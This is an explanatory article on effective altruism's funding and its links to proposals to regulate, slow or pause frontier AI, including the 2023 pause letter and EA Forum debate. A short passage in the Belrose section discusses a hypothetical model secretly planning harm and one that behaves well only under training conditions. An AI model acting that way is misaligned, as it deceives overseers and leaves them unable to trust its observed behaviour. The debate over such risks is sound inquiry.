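# Effective altruism and the campaigns to regulate, slow or pause AI

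## Effective altruism, and the measures proposed for AI

Effective altruism is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. It took shape in the late 2000s around charity for the world's poorest people, and its donors have since become major funders of work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments, AI companies, protest groups and politicians have argued over whether to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), slow it down, pause it or ban its most powerful forms. Opponents often attribute all of these proposals to effective altruists. The French news agency AFP (2026) reported that many in the Trump administration believe the movement fuels unfounded fears about AI.

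Testing that charge requires some knowledge of the movement, which has no leader or common programme, and of the proposals, which differ from one another much more than their critics tend to acknowledge.

### From the drowning child to GiveWell

The founding argument comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who published it in 1972. In his example, someone walking past a pond sees a child drowning. Wading in would ruin an expensive suit, but almost everybody agrees that the walker must do it. Singer argued that the duty is the same if the child is in another country and giving up a comparable comfort would save that child. Two of his premises are moral: one must prevent a grave harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, and distance makes no moral difference. The remaining premise, that a donation saves a life at a modest price, is a factual claim that no philosopher could establish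 by argument.

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does with each dollar. Existing evaluators looked at things like overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP, and a charity can do well on both while achieving very little. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022) reports that one group of donors had given $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. By GiveWell's estimates, that was enough to save about 2,000 lives, mostly those of children under five, at about $4,300 each.

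Those donors belonged to Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009. At a meeting that November, 23 people pledged to give a tenth of their income throughout their working lives to organisations fighting extreme poverty, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Ord promised to give everything he earned above £20,000 a year, which he estimated would come to about £1 million over his career, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Almost 11,500 people in 120 countries have now signed the pledge. In 2014 its purpose changed from fighting poverty in developing countries to improving the lives of others. This was probably the organisation's most consequential change to the pledge for later AI politics, because signatories could now count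 gifts to the prevention of technological catastrophes, as well as to animal welfare.

MacAskill considers the core idea of effective altruism hard to dispute. It is to ask how you can do the most good with your time or money, and then do it. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Yascha Mounk raised the objection that many donors have other aims. A churchgoer gives because she believes the doctrine, and a man gives to his home town because he loves it. Telling them that malaria nets achieve more per dollar assumes a motive they do not have. MacAskill granted that people may also give out of gratitude or loyalty, but held that anyone who is middle class or richer in a rich country should also want to do good impartially, since a few thousand dollars can save a child's life.

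Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic, said in AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* that effective altruism's reliance on metrics overlooks goods that are hard to count, such as a children's theatre in a small rural community. She also objected to "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job to donate the proceeds, because it excuses whatever the job involves.

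Effective altruists usually compare whole causes before they compare charities, and they do so by three factors:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that would come from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that each 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three cancels the middle terms and leaves good per dollar. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million but by only 0.01% in one that has $10 billion, so donors who follow the formula tend to favour subjects that hardly anyone else funds. This explains much of what outsiders find odd about the movement. The formula's weakness is that its inputs vary enormously in quality. Researchers can measure the effect of a bed net in a controlled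 trial, but nearly every number used for AI is a judgement.

### How AI became a leading cause

Longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority of our time, developed among effective altruist philosophers such as MacAskill. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If humanity would otherwise have lasted for a thousand more generations of the same size, the figure is about 800 million. By this arithmetic, even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything a donor can do about malaria. But the argument depends on the one-in-ten-thousand estimate, which no trial can establish, and a person who distrusts such estimates has good reason to keep donating mosquito nets to prevent malaria.

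Longtermism led effective altruists to give weight to extinction, but their particular worry about AI came largely from the rationalist community, which formed online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could wipe out humanity. The two groups overlap heavily in membership and share a habit of reasoning in probabilities, as AFP noted, but they remain distinct. Yudkowsky was writing about AI before effective altruism existed, and effective altruism focused on poverty before it turned to AI.

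The movement's own surveys show its priorities shifting towards AI. Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses to the newest one in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*. Global health and poverty led clearly in 2015, but AI risk had drawn level by 2024, when 35% of respondents made it a top priority and 30% said the same of global health. About 70% rated each of them as a top or near-top priority. The more engaged respondents were, the more they prioritised AI risk. Highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents would have given 29.7% and 45.8%. People who fill in a long questionnaire are presumably more engaged than those who do not, so the survey may well overstate how highly AI risk ranks among everyone who gives on effective altruist principles.

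Concern about AI still depends on longtermism, but less than one might suppose. Respondents split into clusters for and against the claim that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and average agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024 while the priority of AI rose. Those who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category, but that category's label also included global catastrophic risks, so someone who expects an AI disaster within ten years would naturally have chosen it. Agreement with longtermism itself was only moderately correlated with a higher rating for AI. The 800,000 lives in the example above are a large number even though they include no one unborn.

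Of those who answered the 2024 survey, 70% lean left, 68.8% are men and 75% are white, and their average age is 32.4. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites these figures to explain why the movement makes an easy political target. The figures describe only the respondents, because nobody knows the make-up of the wider community.

### The collapse of FTX

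Sam Bankman-Fried was for some years the best-known practitioner of earning to give. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and he was a member of Giving What We Can. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Giving What We Can concluded that he had broken its principles. His case became the standard example of Schiller's complaint that a promise to donate can excuse any way of making money.

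The damage FTX did to the movement's reputation is plain, but the damage to its finances is harder to establish. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, at first interpreted the grant records as showing a steady decline from 2022 onwards, but withdrew that interpretation after other people supplied data on missing funders and unpublished grants. Two Oxford institutes close to the movement, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have also shut down, according to the accounts of EV UK (2025), a charity that shared offices with them. The accounts give no grounds for attributing the closures to FTX.

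In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) count the people who take part in the programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. They report that participation declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. That year some 58,000 people were "exploring" effective altruism, 10,000 were actively involved and 4,900 were starting to act on its principles in a substantial way. These groups are nested, so they cannot be added together, and the largest is defined so loosely that reading three pages of a website is enough to be counted. The number of committed people, a few thousand, is more useful. It is small for a movement that officials in Washington treat as a national force, which is one reason the movement's money attracts so much attention.

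### Where the money goes

In November 2026 Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered the charge that his movement is really about AI. He said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis now, but that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI". Singer agreed, telling AP that AI safety is "not the majority element".

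The best check is *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo by a Giving What We Can staff member. It estimates how more than 70 organisations that raise or direct such money divided it in 2025. The shares are rough and based on a spreadsheet he has not published.

| Money moved in 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risk | Animal welfare | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
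| All organisations | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving | 35% | 50% | 10% | – |
| GiveWell | 100% | – | – | – |
| All except those two | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Robinson was therefore right about 2025, and by a wider margin than the table's first row suggests, because catastrophic risk includes pandemics as well as AI. He was also right about the longer run, at least for the largest donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $4 billion, and the largest share went to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

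At the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, however, AI had already caught up with global health in 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna mainly fund this grantmaker, which was called Open Philanthropy until that year. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, so Moore's 35% for global health comes to roughly $350 million. That is consistent with Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), which gives a figure of over $400 million for people and farm animals together. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to AI safety, security and training people for the field at $351 million, and says it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026.

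GiveWell is growing at a similar pace. It made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to make about $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Some of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two organisations' totals would count it twice. The AI figure is also complicated, because it includes large grants that recipients will spend over two or three years. Global health may still receive more than AI in 2026, because Coefficient Giving also funds it outside GiveWell, but "much more" looks doubtful for the year in which Robinson was speaking.

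The result also depends on which funders are counted. One of Jacco's readers pointed out that being an effective altruist funder is a matter of degree, and that evidence-based work on global health is older than the movement. A broader definition would include more aid money and so favour Robinson. A definition limited to funders of catastrophic-risk work would do the opposite, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund put about 86% of its 2025 money into AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For the politics of AI, the overall average matters less than the shift by the largest funder, which has moved furthest towards AI.

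### Eight measures, from disclosure to prohibition

The proposals for frontier AI range from publishing documents to banning a technology outright. The table arranges them roughly by how much development each would stop.

| Measure | What developers would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | California's SB 53, a law of 2025 |
| Outside audits | Let independent auditors check their compliance | California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 |
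| Licensing | Obtain official permission for the most capable models | The framework that US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward in 2023 |
| Conditional pause | Halt if a model shows a specified danger that existing safeguards do not cover | The AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its first version of 2023 |
| Slowdown | Advance more slowly, in coordination with rivals, without stopping | The essay of September 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for one, as AFP reported |
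| Fixed-term pause | Stop training more capable models for a set time | The open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which asked for at least six months |
| Indefinite pause | Stop with no end date, or until stated conditions hold | Yudkowsky's call in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs |
| Ban on superintelligence | Never build superintelligence; weaker AI stays legal | The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 |

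Disclosure, audits and licensing are forms of frontier regulation, which imposes binding duties while development continues. The other measures restrict development itself, and can be ranked by severity only roughly. For example, a firm that sells today's chatbots could keep improving them under a ban on superintelligence, but not during a six-month pause. The 2025 statement also allows the ban to be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so in practice the ban is close to an indefinite pause on one kind of system.

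The measures in the table rest on different beliefs, so someone who supports the mildest will not necessarily come to support the strictest. A supporter of disclosure need only think that the public should know what a company has found out about its own product. To support a pause, a person has to think that continuing is worse than stopping, even after accounting for any medicines or other benefits the delay would postpone. Forlini notes that many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could do both great good and great harm. They can want strict audits and fear a moratorium without contradicting themselves.

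Some people favour regulation as a way to avoid a halt. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, which she says the United States regulated almost out of existence because of early accidents. She told Forbes India that more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. Her argument favours the measures at the top of the table over those at the bottom.

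People also disagree about coordination. A single state can require disclosure from every company that does business there. But a company that slows down alone just gives its rivals the lead, and a country that does so has the same problem with other countries. Many people would accept a slowdown that bound everyone, with inspections, but would oppose one that bound only their own side. Supporters of a pause reply that nobody will negotiate a shared slowdown until somebody asks for it.

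Sceptics of a fixed-term pause worry that companies would keep buying chips during it and train much larger models as soon as it ended, and that the public might not agree to a second pause when the danger was greater. These concerns favour a conditional pause, which takes effect only if there is evidence of danger. Critics of that approach answer that tests can miss the danger, and that a company that sets its own conditions can also change them.

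Supporting a strict measure does not reliably mean supporting a milder one either. A person who wants superintelligence banned may oppose licensing because a licence gives official approval to the companies that hold one, or because only large firms can bear its cost. The second worry is about regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, shapes rules for its own benefit. A campaigner who hopes for a pause may publicly ask for audits because audits have a chance of passing. A demand is therefore imperfect evidence of belief, and a grant for work on audits is even weaker evidence that the donor wants a ban.

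### Five questions for each campaign

Finding out whether a campaign belongs with the others, and whether effective altruism is behind it, requires looking at five things separately.

1. Do the actors share beliefs? People can sign the same petition out of fear of extinction, anger about jobs or religious conviction, and only some of those reasons have anything to do with effective altruism.
2. Do they share demands? Here the test is which of the eight measures they ask for, and whether they oppose any that their supposed allies support.
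3. Do they share money? Grant records can often settle this. A grant shows that a funder thought well of the recipient's work; it does not show that the funder chose the recipient's demands.
4. Do they share people? Careers, board seats and friendships reveal contact between organisations, and leave open who influenced whom.
5. Do they coordinate under a common identity? Joint planning is good evidence of a single movement. Refusing the name is weak evidence against one, since the name has been costly to carry ever since FTX. Tuna, who has funded more of this work than almost anyone, told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

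## The 2023 pause letter and the debate among effective altruists

The fixed-term pause was the first of these measures to become a public cause. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, and days later the Future of Life Institute drew up an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 immediately, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

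The demand was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that AI research in general could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. Labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Besides the pause, the signatories asked for a good deal of frontier regulation, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm, as well as public money for safety research.

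By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). Mila announced that its founder, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the field, had signed too (*Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). The letter's web page now shows 31,810 names. The text raises very different worries, including propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. Its footnotes cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues rejected the letter within days because they thought it promoted longtermist fears and neglected people whom AI was already harming.

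### The institute's money and the companies' response

The institute's co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn is the clearest link to effective altruist funding, because he supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. Other large donors had little to do with the movement. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars on paper. Because the institute had these other donors, it did not need the approval of effective altruism's main funder to publish a letter.

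OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune reported the letter. No leading lab announced a pause afterwards, and the labs carried on training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Governments, however, did begin to work on the kind of standards and rules the institute had hoped for.

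A six-month pause might have changed little even if the labs had agreed to it. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that most people expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run. A lab could therefore have honoured the letter without changing its schedule.

### What a moratorium would need

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists thirty posts, a few of them added later. According to Alexander, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for the simple six-month pause. He called the letter a watered-down compromise between several positions, and said people had signed it to show support for one or another of them.

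The policy researcher David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, complained that people were taking sides on a policy that had no details. He argued that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate pause, and that a company or country that stopped alone would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He therefore could not support any concrete pause proposal then on offer. He wanted an agreement among countries and international corporations, with a body that could ban some future models, require approval for others and let the rest go ahead. Each ban would last indefinitely, but experts could relax it as they became confident that a type of system was safe.

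Manheim wanted governments to act without waiting for the treaty. He said they should make developers register models larger than GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, and enforce existing laws when people used AI to break them. He also asked every country to immediately pass a law, effective in 2025, that would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. This would have put a deadline on the negotiations, but no country passed such a law.

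One commenter objected that Manheim had conflated two kinds of AI. Some of the harms he mentioned came from specialised systems, such as a model that can design toxic chemicals, and halting large language models would not prevent those harms. Manheim replied that governments need to track computing power in both cases.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought Manheim was too particular about details. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) wrote that he would prefer almost any proposal to the status quo if it really stopped progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He saw even a voluntary, temporary pause as a small step in the right direction. Manheim doubted that anyone would believe a company that claimed to have stopped, but Bensinger said a concrete, detailed statement from Google's lab DeepMind would make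 him about 75% confident that it had. That may be enough for someone who expects human extinction otherwise, though a rival government deciding whether to stop its own programme would probably want better evidence.

### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. She began from the premise that states rarely halt new technologies, so whoever wants a halt bears the burden of proof. She then argued that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, requires trial and error because engineers seldom get a complex system right at the first attempt, and that a pause would confine these trials to models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, she cited the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and produced theories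 that she considered useless or misleading.

Belrose was also more optimistic about alignment than most people in the debate. Developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, whereas nobody can read or rewrite the connections in a child's brain. Standard training adjusts all those numbers towards whatever behaviour the developers reward. She argued that if a model were secretly planning murder, training would almost certainly make such plans less likely, because they don't help it earn reward. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned than it was. That judgement applied to the models of 2023, and other participants disputed it even then.

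Belrose's last premise was that campaigners should judge the pause they are likely to get rather than an ideal one. She expected some Western countries to pause and others to carry on. The least cautious researchers would then work for labs abroad, and illegal labs would rent computers in countries without a ban. She also opposed a global pause because she feared that any authority strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

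One reader answered that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so the usual burden of proof does not apply to a technology that carries such a risk. Others disputed the optimism about training. Developers reward what a model does during training, so a model that has learned to behave well only under those conditions may earn the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Researchers in 2023 had no reliable way to distinguish the two. If that objection is right, good behaviour from GPT-4 was poor evidence of how stronger successors would behave.

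Manheim disputed Belrose's pessimism about treaties, arguing that states had banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and that arms agreements had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world tyranny. He and others also described a pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules existed. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does not guarantee that the rules will follow, and asked whether a pause that led to nothing would be worse than no pause.

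### The overhang argument

The most technical objection to a pause is that the size of training runs could jump when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for a training run grows fivefold each year. If the largest run today uses 1 unit, the largest a year from now will use 5, and developers will have done runs of 2, 3 and 4 units along the way. But if a pause holds the largest run at 1 unit for a year while the supply of chips keeps growing, a company can start a run of 5 units the day the pause ends, or 25 units if the pause lasts two years. People call the unused capacity an overhang.

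In this example, the largest run after a year uses 5 units with or without the pause, so the pause does not lead to more powerful AI. The danger is that developers get there in one large step, skipping the intermediate models on which they could have found and corrected mistakes. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden leaps like this.

The size of the expected leap depends heavily on why computing power grows. By her own figure, chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, hardware improves sixteenfold in ten years, but only by about 32% in one year and 15% in six months. A fivefold annual increase therefore also requires companies to spend far more on chips. They may not do so if they cannot use the chips for frontier training, although they could still want them for running existing models. The argument also assumes that governments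 would lift the limits all at once, and that developers could immediately make good use of five times the computing power without the experience they would have gained from smaller steps.

Critics of Belrose called sudden release a straw man, since nobody was proposing to remove every limit at once. A regulator could let the permitted size of training runs rise on a schedule. Governments could also restrict the production of chips, though many other industries need them. Belrose answered that even a gradual phase-out would let training hardware improve faster than it would have without a pause, and she doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

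Better algorithms create a second overhang, which is harder to control because strict limits on chips would do little to prevent it. If researchers find ways during a pause to get more out of each chip, the first large training run afterwards also benefits. A ban on large runs might even push researchers towards such work, because they would have no other way to make progress.

### From a temporary pause to an indefinite one

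Matthew Barnett, another participant, left open whether a brief pause would be good and asked whether it would stay brief. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. In 2011 Germany suspended part of its nuclear power industry for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit. An AI pause might follow the same course, because governments would probably want proof of safety before lifting it. Barnett doubted that anyone could provide such proof in six months, or possibly even in decades.

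He then argued that a long pause would need ever stricter enforcement. He estimated that a human-level AI could eventually be trained with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost only around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a worldwide ban on hardware raised the cost by 1,000%, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and they spread through published research, which a government could stop only by policing speech. A country that broke the ban might become enormously rich. Barnett concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

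Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also written for the debate, accepted much of this but concluded that states would end a pause rather than submit to totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26% of humanity already lived in closed autocracies. Alexander thought fear of a world dictatorship was silly, because global treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign them or ignore what they signed. He also expected people who dislike AI to stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops. On this view, Barnett's reasoning shows that a pause would probably be temporary, which is a much smaller objection.

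Manheim was willing to accept restrictions with no end date, provided they covered only dangerous systems. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work that makes power stations safer. He said nobody knew how much time safety research would need, so it was foolhardy not to build a stop button. Barnett opposed an indefinite pause but was sympathetic to some frontier regulation, including compulsory liability insurance and licences for deploying powerful systems.

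### Taking the case to the public

Holly Elmore, who later led the American branch of the protest organisation PauseAI, supported a global and indefinite pause, but she mainly argued that people worried about AI had spent years seeking influence inside companies and governments and had hardly tried public pressure. She had previously campaigned for animals, where polite negotiators work alongside groups that stage protests. A company is more willing to sign a modest agreement when the alternative is a hostile campaign. Scholars of social movements call this a radical flank effect, in which a moderate group gains or loses because a more radical one pursues a similar cause.

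Elmore believed that the public was ready to support a pause. In the week after the letter, the polling firm YouGov found that 58–61% of American adults supported one, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% support when it repeated the question. She also thought a pause was practical, because very few companies could afford frontier training and nearly all of them bought their chips from Nvidia. In her view, campaigners should push for companies to have to prove their products safe, instead of critics having to prove them dangerous, and could leave drafting the law to others. She also thought "pause AI" was a better message than "align AI" because a stranger could understand it.

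Elmore's one serious worry was that Donald Trump might take up the slogan, leading his opponents to reject it and making AI safety a partisan issue. Several readers thought she had passed over this too quickly, at a time when both American parties seemed willing to discuss AI risk. Others feared that angry protests would make the cause look unreasonable. Elmore replied that AI would become political anyway and that hostility sometimes works where nothing else does, though she ruled out violence. Another reader pointed out that Americans were among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, so support for a pause in American polls did not imply support elsewhere.

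Her post received 263 points from users and Belrose's received 141. Hers was the highest score among the posts that the EA Forum lists for the debate. Users can upvote an argument without agreeing with it, so the scores are only a rough guide to opinion, but both positions clearly had an audience among effective altruists.

### Karnofsky's case for conditional pauses

Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who was then working at Open Philanthropy, joined the discussion in October. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and on the course they were then following. If it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. The pause would cover training runs, the production of specialised chips and major advances in algorithms, and could last for decades, perhaps with small steps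 forward in between.

He nevertheless declined to campaign for it, because he expected campaigners to get something worse. A partial pause might bind some countries and not others, or stop large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. He was unsure about such compromises. He thought an American law that stopped training runs above a set size, with broad public support, would probably be good even without foreign agreement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought it would probably be bad to impose a pause by executive order, which the next president would probably cancel.

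Karnofsky preferred conditional pauses, which companies would write into responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. He valued these policies mainly because people could accept them without agreeing about the risk. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away can promise to stop if a test finds it next year, because they don't expect that to happen. The companies would also gain practice designing rules, which governments could then make stricter. He insisted that voluntary policies would not remove the need for regulation.

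Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader asked whether this explained why he supported the policies AI companies preferred despite wanting a pause. Critics also complained that the policies did not specify when a company would stop, or for how long. A defender of Anthropic's policy pointed to its written commitment to pause if specified safeguards were missing. A commenter accepted that the policy specified when Anthropic would stop, but noted that the passages the defender cited set no length for the pause.

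The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy made a harsher complaint, that many people in AI safety privately believed progress should already have stopped but misled everyone else about their views by publicly supporting milder measures. Karnofsky, at least, had stated his belief openly. He replied to the general worry by saying that agreeing on some conditions for stopping does not prevent anyone from adding more later. That is true only if the companies and governments that accept the first conditions remain willing to tighten them.

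### An illustration: when does a pause lower the risk?

People who want exactly the same outcome can disagree about a pause because they predict different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause, 6% if a pause holds and 12% if it fails. If the chance that it holds is p, then

risk with a pause = 6% × p + 12% × (1 − p) = 12% − 6% × p

The risk with a pause is below 10% only if p is greater than one third. Someone who gives the pause an even chance of working should support it, since the risk falls to 9%, but at one chance in five they should oppose it, since the risk rises to 10.8%. The other inputs matter just as much. In the table below, the risk without a pause is always 10%.

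| Belief about the pause | Risk if it holds | Risk if it fails | Chance of holding needed | Risk at an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6% | 12% | over 33% | 9% |
| Safety research gains little from the extra time | 9% | 12% | over 67% | 10.5% |
| A failed pause sets off a reckless race | 6% | 20% | over 71% | 13% |
| A failed pause does no harm | 6% | 10% | any chance at all | 8% |
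| Enforcement brings its own catastrophe | 11% | 12% | no chance is enough | 11.5% |

The second and last rows resemble Belrose's position, the third Karnofsky's fear of a partial pause, and the fourth Bensinger's willingness to accept small steps. None of the three could measure these inputs. A government can also improve its odds by negotiating first and signing only if enough rivals do, as Alexander suggested, because some failures would then leave it no worse off.

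Values still matter somewhat. In the starting example, an evenly uncertain person gains one percentage point of safety, which makes the choice easy if only catastrophe counts. Barnett also counted the harm to people now alive, who would miss cures and prosperity during a long pause even if it succeeded. But he gave predictions at least as much space as values, and Manheim said after the debate that Belrose had convinced him that most of the disagreement was about what would happen.

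Manheim also came to think that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, and Barnett mostly persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Karnofsky had changed his mind before the debate. A few years earlier he had not wanted a pause, but by 2023 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models and that slightly larger ones might be dangerous. He joined Anthropic in 2025. The same year Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, so his doubts about delay do not seem to have weakened. Elmore continued to campaign for a pause and later broke with effective altruism.

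## Grant-funded AI policy staff in Washington, London and Brussels

When effective altruists were debating a pause in the autumn of 2023, the movement's largest funder was already paying for people to work on AI policy in Washington. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows got their posts through a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022.

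### How a Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, previously recruited staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that engineers without policy experience were risky to hire, and that hiring policy people and teaching them the basics of AI was often easier. He started the fellowship to give technical people a way into policy work.

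Horizon selects the fellows itself, and for 2027 it is using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly online, and learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach the offices they would like to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Both the fellow and the host must agree to the match. Most fellows start work in the summer. Junior fellows serve for six months and the others for a year, and some stay for a second term.

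Horizon pays its fellows throughout the placement. The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. The host assigns and supervises the work. Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By Horizon's count, more than 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government.

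Open Philanthropy's founders are still the largest known source of the money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors whose names may never be made public. The effective altruist share could therefore be well above 39%.

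### The rules for outside-paid staff

Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies. Under the Act, as codified in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, and the head of the agency can add two more. One of the non-profit's main functions must be to provide research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The Act plainly covers a fellow at the Department of Defense, but it is much less clear whether it covers one in a senator's office, because its definition of a federal agency lists executive agencies, courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of members of Congress.

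Congress's own rules seem to explain the placements there better. The House generally forbids private payment for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. It also tells members not to assign a fellow any duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation. A rule in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires senators to disclose who pays a fellow and how much.

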